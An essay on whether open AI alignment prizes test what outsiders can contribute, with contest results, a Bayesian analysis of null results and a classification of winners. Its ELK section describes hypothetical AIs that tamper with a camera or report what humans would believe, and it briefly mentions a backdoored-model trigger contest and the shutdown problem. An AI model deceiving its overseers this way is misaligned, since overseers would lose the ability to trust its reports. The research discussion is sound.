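# Do open AI alignment prizes fairly test what outsiders can contribute?

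## What are the open alignment prizes, and what did they report?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A system can score well in training for reasons nobody had in mind, then go wrong in a situation that training did not cover. Many researchers worry most about systems more capable than their human supervisors, who may not notice the fault. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), who founded a contest called the AI Alignment Prize, used the word "alignment" only for work on future AI that exceeds human intelligence, but they included philosophical questions and strategic research on social, economic or political issues.

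An open alignment prize is a contest that pays for ideas or results on alignment and lets anyone enter. Unlike a grant, it pays after the work is done. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, leads a coalition of funders that awards grants to researchers it chooses in advance; Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its fellows were among the recipients. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, calls paying beforehand "push funding" and paying afterwards "pull funding", and argues that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and the sponsor can easily check the answer. Alignment fits the first condition better than the second. OscarD doubts that anyone can yet describe a solution precisely enough to write it into a contest's rules, so a panel has to judge the entries.

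"Outsider" can mean two things, which makes it harder to conclude that philosophers, economists or biologists have little to offer if open contests bring in few important ideas from them. An outsider by discipline trained in a field other than machine learning or alignment research. An outsider by community has no prior ties to the forums, organisations and funders around AI alignment, whatever their training. A philosopher at an alignment institute is an outsider only by discipline, while a machine learning professor who has never looked at an alignment forum is an outsider only by community.

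When the AI Alignment Awards, a contest of 2022–23, named its four judges, one commenter made a quick count and found that they had a single first-author paper at a top machine learning conference between them. The commenter warned that the panel would look "very weird to ML people". The organisers replied that they had picked judges who had thought hard about the contest's two problems, and that few such people exist. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, discussed a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He thought entrants would probably need a general technical background, but not a background in alignment, to do well enough for ARC to want to hire them.

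### The contests and their results

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds in 2017 and 2018, with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After the first, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, reported more and better entries than they had hoped for and tripled the planned pool of $5,000. In the second round Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) again paid out more than planned. Entries fell in the third round. In their report on it, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) guessed that two and a half months was too short and gave entrants until the end of the year for the next one. The fourth round drew even fewer entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize in their post on it, *Announcement*. In the comments, an organiser attributed the high early turnout to novelty. One entrant suspected that people had seen the winners'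 polished work and given up, and recalled feeling that way in round two.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in early 2022. ELK is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. ARC wrote in *ELK prize results* that the number and quality of submissions had surprised it and that several contained something new, though most explored approaches its researchers had also considered.

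The AI Alignment Awards asked for short essays on either goal misgeneralisation or the shutdown problem. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The shutdown problem is how to make sure a powerful system will let people turn it off. The Awards published the winning entries in July 2023, with a judge's comment on each.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, held its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on how likely it is that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI roughly as an AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy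 AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) gives the results. The contest is only loosely related to the other prizes, because entrants could win without proposing an alignment method.

| Contest | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Money | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 3 Nov–31 Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Mowshowitz and colleagues |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 15 Jan–1 Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev |
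| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 15 Apr–30 June 2018 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 15 July–31 Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev |
| ELK prize | Jan–15 Feb 2022 | 197 proposals | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | Alignment Research Center |
| AI Alignment Awards | Nov 2022–1 May 2023 | 118 | 7 prizes, 5 honourable mentions | about $66,000 | AI Alignment Awards |
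| AI Worldviews Contest | Mar–31 May 2023 | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | Schukraft |

The prizes counted entries differently, and the entries varied widely in length. The Alignment Research Center counted proposals, and one person could send several. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists 30 proposals from 25 people among those that arrived before 14 January. For the AI Alignment Prize, Mowshowitz and Slepnev counted people in the third round and entries in the others. Entries to the AI Alignment Awards were 500-word essays, while the paper that won first prize in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize was 67 pages long. The prize money for the AI Alignment Awards is the sum of the seven listed prizes, $61,000, and five honourable mentions at $1,000 each, although the organisers list six people as honourable mentions.

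Two of the contests also offered much larger prizes than they awarded. The Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, offered $50,000 for a proposal that ARC's researchers had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC's highest award was $20,000. The AI Alignment Awards advertised up to $100,000 but warned that anything above $20,000 would require an exceptional submission, and its top winner received $16,000. So neither panel judged any entry worth the top sum. This is weak evidence about outsiders, because established alignment researchers could also enter, and none of them won the top sum either.

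Another open prize, described in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*, was for substantial contributions to the mathematical theory of a few listed topics. OscarD mentions a $50,000 competition, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had tampered with. The organisers of that competition knew the right answer in advance, unlike the sponsors of the contests in the table.

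### The ELK problem

The ELK prize was the largest of these contests by entries and by money, and it asked for an unusually specific kind of answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set the problem in an imaginary vault with a diamond inside. An AI operates the vault's many sensors and traps, which are too complicated for the owner to run, and the owner watches the room through a camera. The core of the AI is a trained model called the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good.

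The footage can look good even when the diamond is not safe. The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the owner, seeing a diamond, will approve it. To forecast the footage so accurately, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues write that it "knows" (their quotation marks) about the tampering, and they want to extract this latent knowledge.

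They therefore attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases that they understand themselves, for instance ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
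- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training question, because in those cases people believe the truth. When a clever plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. Perfect labels therefore favor neither one during training. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the direct translator.

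Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which lets them argue about which reporter a given method would produce. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a fact about the world and the arrows show which facts depend on which. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Direct translation is a function from the predictor's nodes to the person's. In this example, it is a simple search through all the points for the one that holds the diamond. If the predictor's picture of the world is stranger than this, the function could be enormously complicated, and a training process that favours simple or fast models would then tend to produce the human simulator.

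Research on the problem takes the form of a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder then explains what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

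The breaker's world does not have to be likely. This approach, called worst-case analysis, rejects a method if it fails in any conceivable situation. Christiano and colleagues say they are this strict because a method that works on human-level systems might break down soon afterwards with little warning. They also prefer the approach for a practical reason, since rounds with simple imaginary cases go quickly, whereas experiments are slow and messy.

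In one early round of the game, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and then label the footage, so the labels include truths that an observer could miss. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer who never thought of that flaw gives the wrong answer and is penalized. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a perfectly thorough observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter makes no errors in training, but it will still be wrong about any tampering that humans can't understand.

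Entrants to the contest played the builder. Sam Marks, one of the winners, proposed using continuity to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a thief attempts a series of robberies, each time raising a screen with false footage in front of the camera. Raising the screen takes one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The world is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator's answers hardly change, while the human simulator flips from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center countered with a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the set but can greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

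Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since stated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as a causal diagram, in which a variable is latent if the developers cannot observe it. An example is whether the sun was shining at a weather station that measures only rain, wind and temperature. The score that training maximises can depend only on what the developers observe, so the diagram has no arrow from the latent variable to the score. They prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because the system may learn to simulate the evaluation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had suspected something similar in 2022. It told entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and make the training depend on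 the model's structure as well as its answers, an approach that the theorem does not rule out.

### What the organisers wanted

None of the organisers set out to compare people by field of training. Mowshowitz and Slepnev wanted "more and better work" on alignment from anyone who could supply it. When a professional alignment researcher asked whether to stay out to leave room for others, an organiser replied that they did not want to exclude experts. By the end, replying to comments on the fourth round, an organiser had concluded that a prize for the best work was probably not the best use of the money, and that beginners needed gradual rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for study and mentoring.

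The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said a major purpose of its contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It added that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it, and it invited "dumb" questions. Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, said the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". He reported that ARC feared good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The two accounts are broadly compatible, and ARC held a hiring round in the same months. They affect how to read the results, because a contest meant to find recruits can succeed without producing any new ideas if it helps ARC identify people who are good at the task. An entrant who independently reinvents ARC's own approach, for example, has given ARC a reason to hire them.

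The AI Alignment Awards tried hardest to attract beginners. Its organisers told people who had never done alignment research that they were the "main target audience", and said they did not expect newcomers to solve either problem in full. They hoped to find promising researchers, raise awareness of the two problems, and make some progress on them. They seem to have been looking for newcomers who might join the field. They asked readers to pass the announcement to student mailing lists and to any smart friend who was good at puzzles, and when critics brought up the judges, they answered that they had not designed the contest to attract established researchers. A senior economist who wanted to apply their own methods could enter, but the organisers were not specifically seeking such people.

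Open Philanthropy (2023) came closest to asking for outside opinion. It wanted "novel considerations" that could change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The Future Fund, another philanthropic body, had run an earlier competition that collapsed along with its sponsor, and Open Philanthropy also wanted people to publish the essays they had begun for it. Schukraft cautioned that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Separately from the six contest prizes, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it considered the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. The tournament had finished five months before the contest opened.

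## When would a prize result count as evidence about outsiders?

The claim under test is that people trained in other disciplines have ideas that would advance alignment but that alignment researchers lack. PIBBSS, an alignment research organisation, is acting on this claim with a 2026 residency that gives academics six weeks and a mentor to do mathematical alignment research that builds on their existing background. In 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research group, looked at whether to launch an alignment prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Its researcher expected such a prize to attract people from other fields who are as good as some of the best alignment researchers, and imagined a mathematician teaming up with a psychologist and an evolutionary biologist. But the researcher also admitted that alignment may have no tractable questions they could contribute to.

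A null result is a contest outcome in which the judges recognise no important new idea from an outsider. It counts against the claim that outsiders have such ideas only to the extent that the contest would have found them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, wrote in a blog post quoted by Econlib that if seeing something would make a hypothesis more probable, failing to see it must make the hypothesis less probable. How much less depends on how likely the thing was to appear if the hypothesis were true. He gives the example of fossils, which form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never lived.

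### From entrants to recognised ideas

An outsider's idea has to survive several stages before anyone can count it as a success. Multiplying the stages together gives the number of successes to expect:

expected recognised new ideas = N × u × t × q × r

- N is the number of outsiders who enter.
- u is the share of them who understand the problem.
- t is the share of those who also have enough time to work on it.
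- q is the chance that an entrant who has both comes up with an important new idea.
- r is the chance that the judges recognise the idea.

The claim about outsiders is mostly about q. The other four quantities depend heavily on how the organisers publicised the contest, explained the problem, set the deadline and chose the judges. A low value for any of them is a confound, because it could produce the same result whether or not outsiders have something to add.

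Two examples with invented numbers show how much this matters. They use the Poisson approximation, which applies when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If the expected number of successes is m, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−m).

| | Small, hard contest | Large, accessible contest |
|---|---|---|
| N, outsiders who enter | 10 | 200 |
| u, share who understand | 0.2 | 0.8 |
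| t, share with enough time | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| q, chance of an important new idea | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| r, chance the judges recognise it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected recognised ideas | 0.03 | 10.24 |
| Chance of a null result if the claim is true | 97% | 0.004% |
| Belief in the claim after a null result, starting from 50% | 49% | 0.004% |

In both contests, one in ten of the outsiders who understand the problem and have time for it will think of something important. But the small contest has a 97% chance of ending with nothing to report. If it does, someone who began with a 50% belief in the claim, and who thinks a null result is certain if the claim is false, should end at 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 1), or about 49%. After a null result in the large contest, the same person should almost completely abandon the claim.

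Because the factors multiply, one bad stage can spoil a contest that does everything else well. If only one in a hundred entrants to the large contest understood the problem, the expected number of recognised ideas would fall from 10.24 to 0.13, and a null result would be 88% likely even if the claim were true. The last round of the AI Alignment Prize had only ten entries from insiders and outsiders together, so it could provide little evidence about outsiders. The ELK prize drew far more entries, but its value as evidence depends on how many came from outsiders who had understood the problem.

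The organisers also can't always improve one factor without making another worse. A bigger prize should raise N, for instance, but it may lower the average q. A colleague of the researcher at Rethink Priorities suspected that the people whom money attracts may not be the best researchers, since those with established careers in computer science already earn well and would give up a lot by switching.

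### Why a success can outweigh a failure

A single success in the small contest would be far stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that if the claim is false, only one outsider in a thousand, rather than one in ten, would have an important idea after understanding the problem and finding the time. The small contest then has a 3% chance of producing a recognised idea if the claim is true and a 0.03% chance if it is false. A success would therefore raise a 50% belief in the claim to 99%, while a failure would still lower it only to 49%.

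A success is stronger evidence than a failure because a success requires every stage to have worked for at least one person, while a failure could have happened at any stage. The philosopher Elliott Sober has defended the theory of common ancestry in a similar way, arguing that finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the theory far more than a persistent gap supports its opponents. Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry*, accepts common ancestry but thinks the argument misses the most serious challenge from the fossil record, which is to the idea that species change gradually. Similarly, many contests without a useful entry would be weak evidence against the claim that some outsiders have useful ideas, but stronger evidence against the more specific claim that outsiders would often produce them if asked.

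Two things limit the asymmetry. First, judges make mistakes in both directions. If one contest in a hundred ended with the judges hailing an idea that was unsound, or that specialists already knew, a success in the small contest would raise a 50% belief to only about 79%, and getting back to 99% would require later scrutiny of the idea. Second, the asymmetry holds only for weak contests. In the large, accessible contest, a success is close to certain if the claim is true, and about 10% likely even if only one outsider in a thousand has something to offer. One recognised idea would therefore raise a 50% belief to 91%, whereas a null result would reduce it to almost zero. Anyone who thinks the contests so far were strong tests should take their failures seriously and be less impressed by a single winner.

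### Shared obstacles, and the need for insiders

The calculation for the large contest assumes that each entrant succeeds or fails independently. This is often wrong, and the error can be enormous. The value r = 0.8 could mean that the judges have an 80% chance of recognising each good idea. It could also mean that there is an 80% chance that the judges can recognise the kind of idea outsiders bring and a 20% chance that they can't recognise it at all. The expected number of recognised ideas is 10.24 in both cases. But in the second case the chance of a null result, if the claim is true, is 20% rather than 0.004%. A null result would then lower a 50% belief in the claim to 17%, and adding more entrants wouldn't lower it further, because the same judges would assess them all.

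The same thing happens if every outsider has to learn the problem from one confusing document, or if the rules allow only one form of answer. Repeating the contest would add little evidence, since a second null result would have the same cause as the first. A contest with different judges, a different explanation of the problem or a different type of question would add much more, even if fewer people entered.

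A null result is also weak evidence about outsiders unless we know how insiders do on the same task. To find out, a prize could give experienced alignment researchers the same question and the same number of hours, with judges who don't know who wrote what. If the insiders produce nothing important either, the task was too hard or the judges were too strict, and the result isn't evidence against outsiders in particular. If the insiders produce five good ideas and the outsiders none, the two groups do differ, though the reason may be that the insiders already understood the problem better.

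Insiders have plenty of null results too. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) discussed the failure of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to find a coherent mathematical account of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. He thought this was "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable, because society had spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. Rethink Priorities guessed that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety by 2022, including non-technical work, against 7 million on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Both figures are little more than guesses, but compared with either, a few weeks of part-time work by outsiders is hard to treat as a thorough search.

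### Yudkowsky's case against outside geniuses

The best-known argument that outsiders would fail even in a good contest comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI built on the current path will kill everyone. Point 40 is about people with proven brilliance in other fields. Yudkowsky writes that nobody can pay such people $5 million each and expect great alignment work in return, and gives three reasons:

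- They proved themselves in fields with tight feedback loops, where it is quickly clear which results are good, and may not do equally well without that feedback.
- They chose a field where others could easily see their brilliance, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
- The ability to do this work is so rare that any given genius probably lacks it.

Yudkowsky concludes that they probably don't know where the real difficulties lie, don't understand what needs doing, and can't tell good work from bad. He thinks their funders can't either, unless he stands over their shoulders. In point 38 on the list, he describes AI safety as a field that makes no real progress and couldn't recognise progress if it happened, so another billion dollars would mostly buy noise. In point 39, he writes that he worked out the dangers unprompted and has little hope for people who needed someone else's argument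 to persuade them.

Yudkowsky expects u, q and r in the formula all to be low. His argument is strong because of his reason for expecting a low u. He thinks that seeing where the difficulty lies is a large part of the ability that alignment research requires, and he says he doesn't know how to train it into people. If he is right, an outsider who reads the problem carefully, has months to spare and still proposes something that misses the point is showing a real lack of ability. Outsiders' defenders therefore can't simply assume that poor understanding is a confound that better teaching and a longer deadline would remove. They need evidence that understanding improves with teaching and that good ideas follow when it does.

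The argument about funders, however, weakens any attempt to use the prizes to support the sceptic's other arguments. If judges can't tell good alignment work from bad, they will miss important ideas even if outsiders have them, so a null result will be very weak evidence about q. A sceptic can argue that outsiders lack the ability, that the judges can't detect it, or both, but a sceptic who says the judges can't detect it can't also use their verdicts as proof that outsiders lack it.

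Much of point 40 applies to insiders as well. Yudkowsky thinks that very few people anywhere can do the work, and that most of those who call themselves AI safety researchers cannot. He concedes that highly talented people, especially those in their twenties who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, are more likely than a random person to make a core contribution. He also has somewhat more hope for a credible promise of "big money" to anyone who has produced good work than for paying people in advance because they look promising. An open prize pays after the fact, as he prefers, although the ELK prize's top offer was a hundredth of the sum in his example.

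The three reasons differ in strength. The one about career choice is weak, because most established scientists picked their field before alignment was a career option. The one about feedback is better, but it applies to some disciplines more than others. Mathematicians can check a proof, but philosophers and historians spend their careers on questions where nobody can quickly settle who is right, so they may be used to the conditions Yudkowsky has in mind. However, outsiders to philosophy can't easily tell which philosophers are good. The claim that the ability is rare is plausible, though Yudkowsky mostly relies on his own experience of the field to support it. A rare ability is also a reason to search widely, since a funder who can't identify the right people in advance would want to try many people.

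Christiano disputes several of the premises. He thinks researchers can already get a lot of feedback on alignment from small-scale models of the failures they fear, from standards of interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) that nobody yet meets, and from open theoretical questions. He also thinks that checking an idea is much easier than producing one in almost every domain. He makes this point about people checking the work of AI systems, but if it holds for contests too, r need not be low. He doubts that Yudkowsky has special insight into how research gets done, and cites a bet in which Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson. But he largely agrees with Yudkowsky that relatively few researchers work effectively on the most important problems, partly because people drift towards whatever is most tractable.

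Point 41 of *AGI Ruin* comes closer to a test. Yudkowsky argues there that a core researcher is someone who could have written the list unprompted, and that nobody else had done so. Christiano answers that the list is mainly rhetoric and teaching, which other researchers had no reason to prioritize. He adds that the ELK report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which are also on Yudkowsky's list. His answer seems right. The absence of a rival list is also a null result, and it is weak evidence if few people were trying to write one.

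Later reviewers have mostly not addressed point 40. In *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, Lawsen (2022) went through the technical points one by one but thought it would not be productive to answer the section on the state of the field. In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lc checked the list against four years of AI progress in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. The writer still agreed with most of it, but found that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's and that many of the arguments relied on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". On the section containing point 40, lc declined to give a verdict, saying that someone outside the field lacks the experience to dispute it.

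The 2026 review doesn't refute point 40, because a person can misjudge how AI will develop and still be right about who can do alignment research. But accepting point 40 means trusting Yudkowsky to tell good work from bad when almost nobody else can. His mixed record on the technical questions is some reason to trust his judgment less.

### Could any result count against outsiders?

One objection to listing confounds is that if every null result can be put down to hard reading, short deadlines or narrow judges, then no result could ever count against outsiders, and the claim is empty. Two scenarios from Rethink Priorities unintentionally show how easily this could happen. In one, a $1 million pilot contest fails, the entries make it clear that the problem is intractable for outside researchers, and nobody tries again. In the other, the pilot also fails, but the organisers decide that the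 prize was too small to attract enough attention, and run a larger one. The write-up doesn't explain how to tell which had happened.

The statement "some outsider, somewhere, has an idea that would advance alignment" could be verified but never refuted. The philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, worried about such statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which no number of failed searches can refute because there is always somewhere else to look. Popper's own example, quoted in a forum discussion called *Karl Popper summoning demons*, is the theory that some sequence of Latin verses will summon the Devil if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. No number of failed recitals could refute this theory, though a single success would verify it.

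The objection succeeds against that version of the claim, but the confounds can still be real. A deadline may have been too short even if it is convenient for someone to point it out. People who believe in outsiders can fix this by saying beforehand how often they expect good ideas, from whom and under what conditions, and so what result would count against their claim. In the large, accessible contest described earlier, 128 outsiders understand the problem and have enough time. If the claim is that one in ten such people will have an important new idea, a null result all but refutes it. If the claim is one in a hundred, a null result lowers a 50% belief in it to 26%. If it is one in a thousand, the belief falls only to 47%. A smaller number makes the claim harder to refute, but it also gives a funder much less reason to hold a contest, though still some, since a single idea could be worth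 a great deal.

Believers should also say in advance how they will treat the confounds. Organisers can measure t and u, rather than guess them, by asking entrants how many hours they spent and checking whether they can explain the problem correctly. If entrants had enough time and understood the problem, believers can't blame a poor result on a lack of either.

A confound is also more credible if someone raised it before the results were known, and some warnings about the ELK prize came while it was still open. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky encouraged people to enter but cautioned that most of them would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He called the write-up "extremely dense" and the problem "pretty vaguely defined". Because he wrote this before the prize closed, he could not have been inventing a low u to explain away a disappointing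 result.

Sceptics should make a forecast too. One of lc's main complaints about Yudkowsky is that he was regularly the only party in these debates to make no testable predictions. A sceptic who sees an outsider succeed can always reply that the idea was not important, or that the person had stopped being an outsider. Daniel Murfet, for example, gave up a tenured academic post to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn, to alignment. He is now a founder of a new alignment organisation, according to its announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Unless they had agreed on definitions first, a believer could count him as a mathematician who brought in something alignment researchers lacked, and a sceptic could count him as an insider.

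## Who entered, and were they outsiders?

None of the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, the ELK prize or the AI Alignment Awards published data on everyone who entered. The public record consists mainly of the winners' names, so the number of outsiders who entered, N in the formula, is unknown for all three contests. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the first results of the AI Alignment Prize, a reader asked for links to all the entries. An organiser declined, saying much of the prize's value came from directing attention only to the winners. The Alignment Research Center didn't post all the submissions it received either, though it encouraged people to post their own.

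### The named winners

The three contests had 58 winners in total: 14 for the AI Alignment Prize, 34 for the ELK prize and 10 for the AI Alignment Awards. John Maxwell and Abram Demski won in the first two contests and Thane Ruthenis in the last two, so 55 different people won.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) final results for the ELK prize don't include every winner. They name 32 people, including Karnofsky, who couldn't take the money, and someone known only as "P", but omit Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel, whom ARC had announced as winners in the first round. The first-round announcement refers to eight winners but names only seven, apparently because it lists Jacob Hilton twice. In comments on the final results, ARC admitted it had been inconsistent about listing people who had won for more than one idea.

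In the counts below, a winner is an insider by community if they already worked for an alignment organisation or one of its funders, had trained with one, had won an earlier alignment prize, or had long contributed to the forums. A winner is an insider by discipline if they already worked as a machine learning or alignment researcher, whatever they had studied. Hilton has a doctorate in pure mathematics, for example, but counts as an insider by discipline because he was a researcher at OpenAI when he won. Classifying winners by their degrees would make many professional alignment researchers outsiders, and we would learn little about people who still work in other fields. The classifications are based on organisers' labels, employers' announcements, winners' own comments and publicly known jobs.

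| | AI Alignment Prize | ELK prize | AI Alignment Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named winners | 14 | 34 | 10 | 58 |
| Community: insider | 11 | 12 | 6 | 29 |
| Community: outsider | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Community: unclear | 2 | 22 | 4 | 28 |
| Discipline: insider | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| Discipline: outsider | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Discipline: unclear | 4 | 22 | 4 | 30 |

Outsiders are easiest to identify in the AI Alignment Prize, because the organisers gave affiliations in the first two rounds. In the first round, two winners worked at MIRI and two at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent AI from causing large-scale suffering. The organisers called the other two, Maxwell and Alex Mennen, "unaffiliated". But Mennen recalled in the comments that he had thought of one of his winning ideas at AI Summer Fellows 2017, a training programme for people interested in alignment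 research, so he had ties to the community.

In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave a prize to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whom MIRI also described as one of its associates. First prize went to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University and Tom Everitt, who worked both there and at DeepMind. They were probably the winners furthest from the forums, since one reader with notes on their paper had to ask whether Everitt was on the site. The table still counts them as insiders by community because they were already doing alignment research. Wei Dai, who won in the last round, is a clearer mixed case because he is best known for his work in cryptography but had discussed AI risk on the forums for years.

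A few people won repeatedly. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both of MIRI, and Alexander Turner, then a graduate student, won or shared eight of the 17 awards. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave Kosoy $7,500 of the $10,000 and Turner the rest.

ARC did not list the winners' affiliations. At least 12 of the 34 ELK winners had ties to the alignment community, including four DeepMind researchers (Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong) and Nate Thomas, who ran the alignment organisation Redwood Research. At least four were outsiders by discipline: Karnofsky, the mathematician Sam Marks, the astrophysicist Adam Jermyn and the philosopher Derek Shiller. In the first round, Hilton and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov were insiders by both community ties and discipline, Marks was an outsider by discipline, and the other four winners are hard to classify.

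The AI Alignment Awards listed ten people behind seven winning entries. One of them, Ethan Perez, was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers paid only his three co-authors. All four worked at the AI company Anthropic. The two known outsiders by discipline, Paul de Font-Reaulx and Elliott Thornley, were philosophers. Thornley was an insider by community, though, because he worked at an Oxford institute that shared a funder with much of the alignment field.

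No winner in the table is a confirmed outsider by both discipline and community. Of the seven outsiders by discipline, Dai, Karnofsky and Thornley had ties to the community, and it is unclear whether the other four did. Turner is the only confirmed outsider by community, and his discipline is uncertain.

The unclear cases probably include a higher share of outsiders than the clear ones, because a newcomer who wins once and leaves is harder to trace than an insider with a staff page or an earlier paper. Anywhere from none to 65% of the ELK winners could be outsiders by community, so it would be wrong to say that insiders won nearly everything, at least in the largest contest.

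### Holden Karnofsky's entry

Karnofsky shows that someone can be one kind of outsider without being the other. In early 2022 he was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy. He had made his career in philanthropy and had never been a machine learning researcher. In the first round of the ELK prize, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged his proposals to be worth $15,000, but didn't pay him because he was on its board. Only Marks, with $20,000, did better in that round. ARC's final results list Karnofsky under two of the six groups of winning ideas.

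He also had help that most entrants didn't. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky explained that he had reviewed a draft of the ELK report and asked ARC many naive questions about it. He asked, for example, why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem. ARC's researchers had assumed readers would work out the flaws themselves, and they changed the report to explain them. He asked more questions after publication, and one led to a small clarification of the rules.

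ARC offered to answer everyone's clarifying questions in the comments, and to respond to rough outlines of proposals if it had time, so Karnofsky's advantage was a matter of degree. But he could start before the contest was announced, and he already knew the people who had set the problem and thought highly of their research.

His result is good evidence that someone without a career in machine learning can meet ARC's standard for a prize. It is weaker evidence that he drew on philanthropy, or any other field, for an idea that alignment researchers lacked. One of the two groups that include his proposals was the largest in the contest, and ARC's standard didn't require an idea to be new. His success is also limited evidence about people outside the alignment community, who would have had to understand the same report without a draft or a seat on the board.

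People who had followed earlier discussion of the problem also had a head start, because they had seen more proposals and counterexamples than someone who found the announcement later. When ARC announced the contest, it gave retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for proposals they had already made. New entrants then had to deal with the counterexamples to those proposals as well as the ones in the report. Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Viteri, and suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of his prize. Viteri later won $10,000 in the first round.

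### Did anyone win who had another job?

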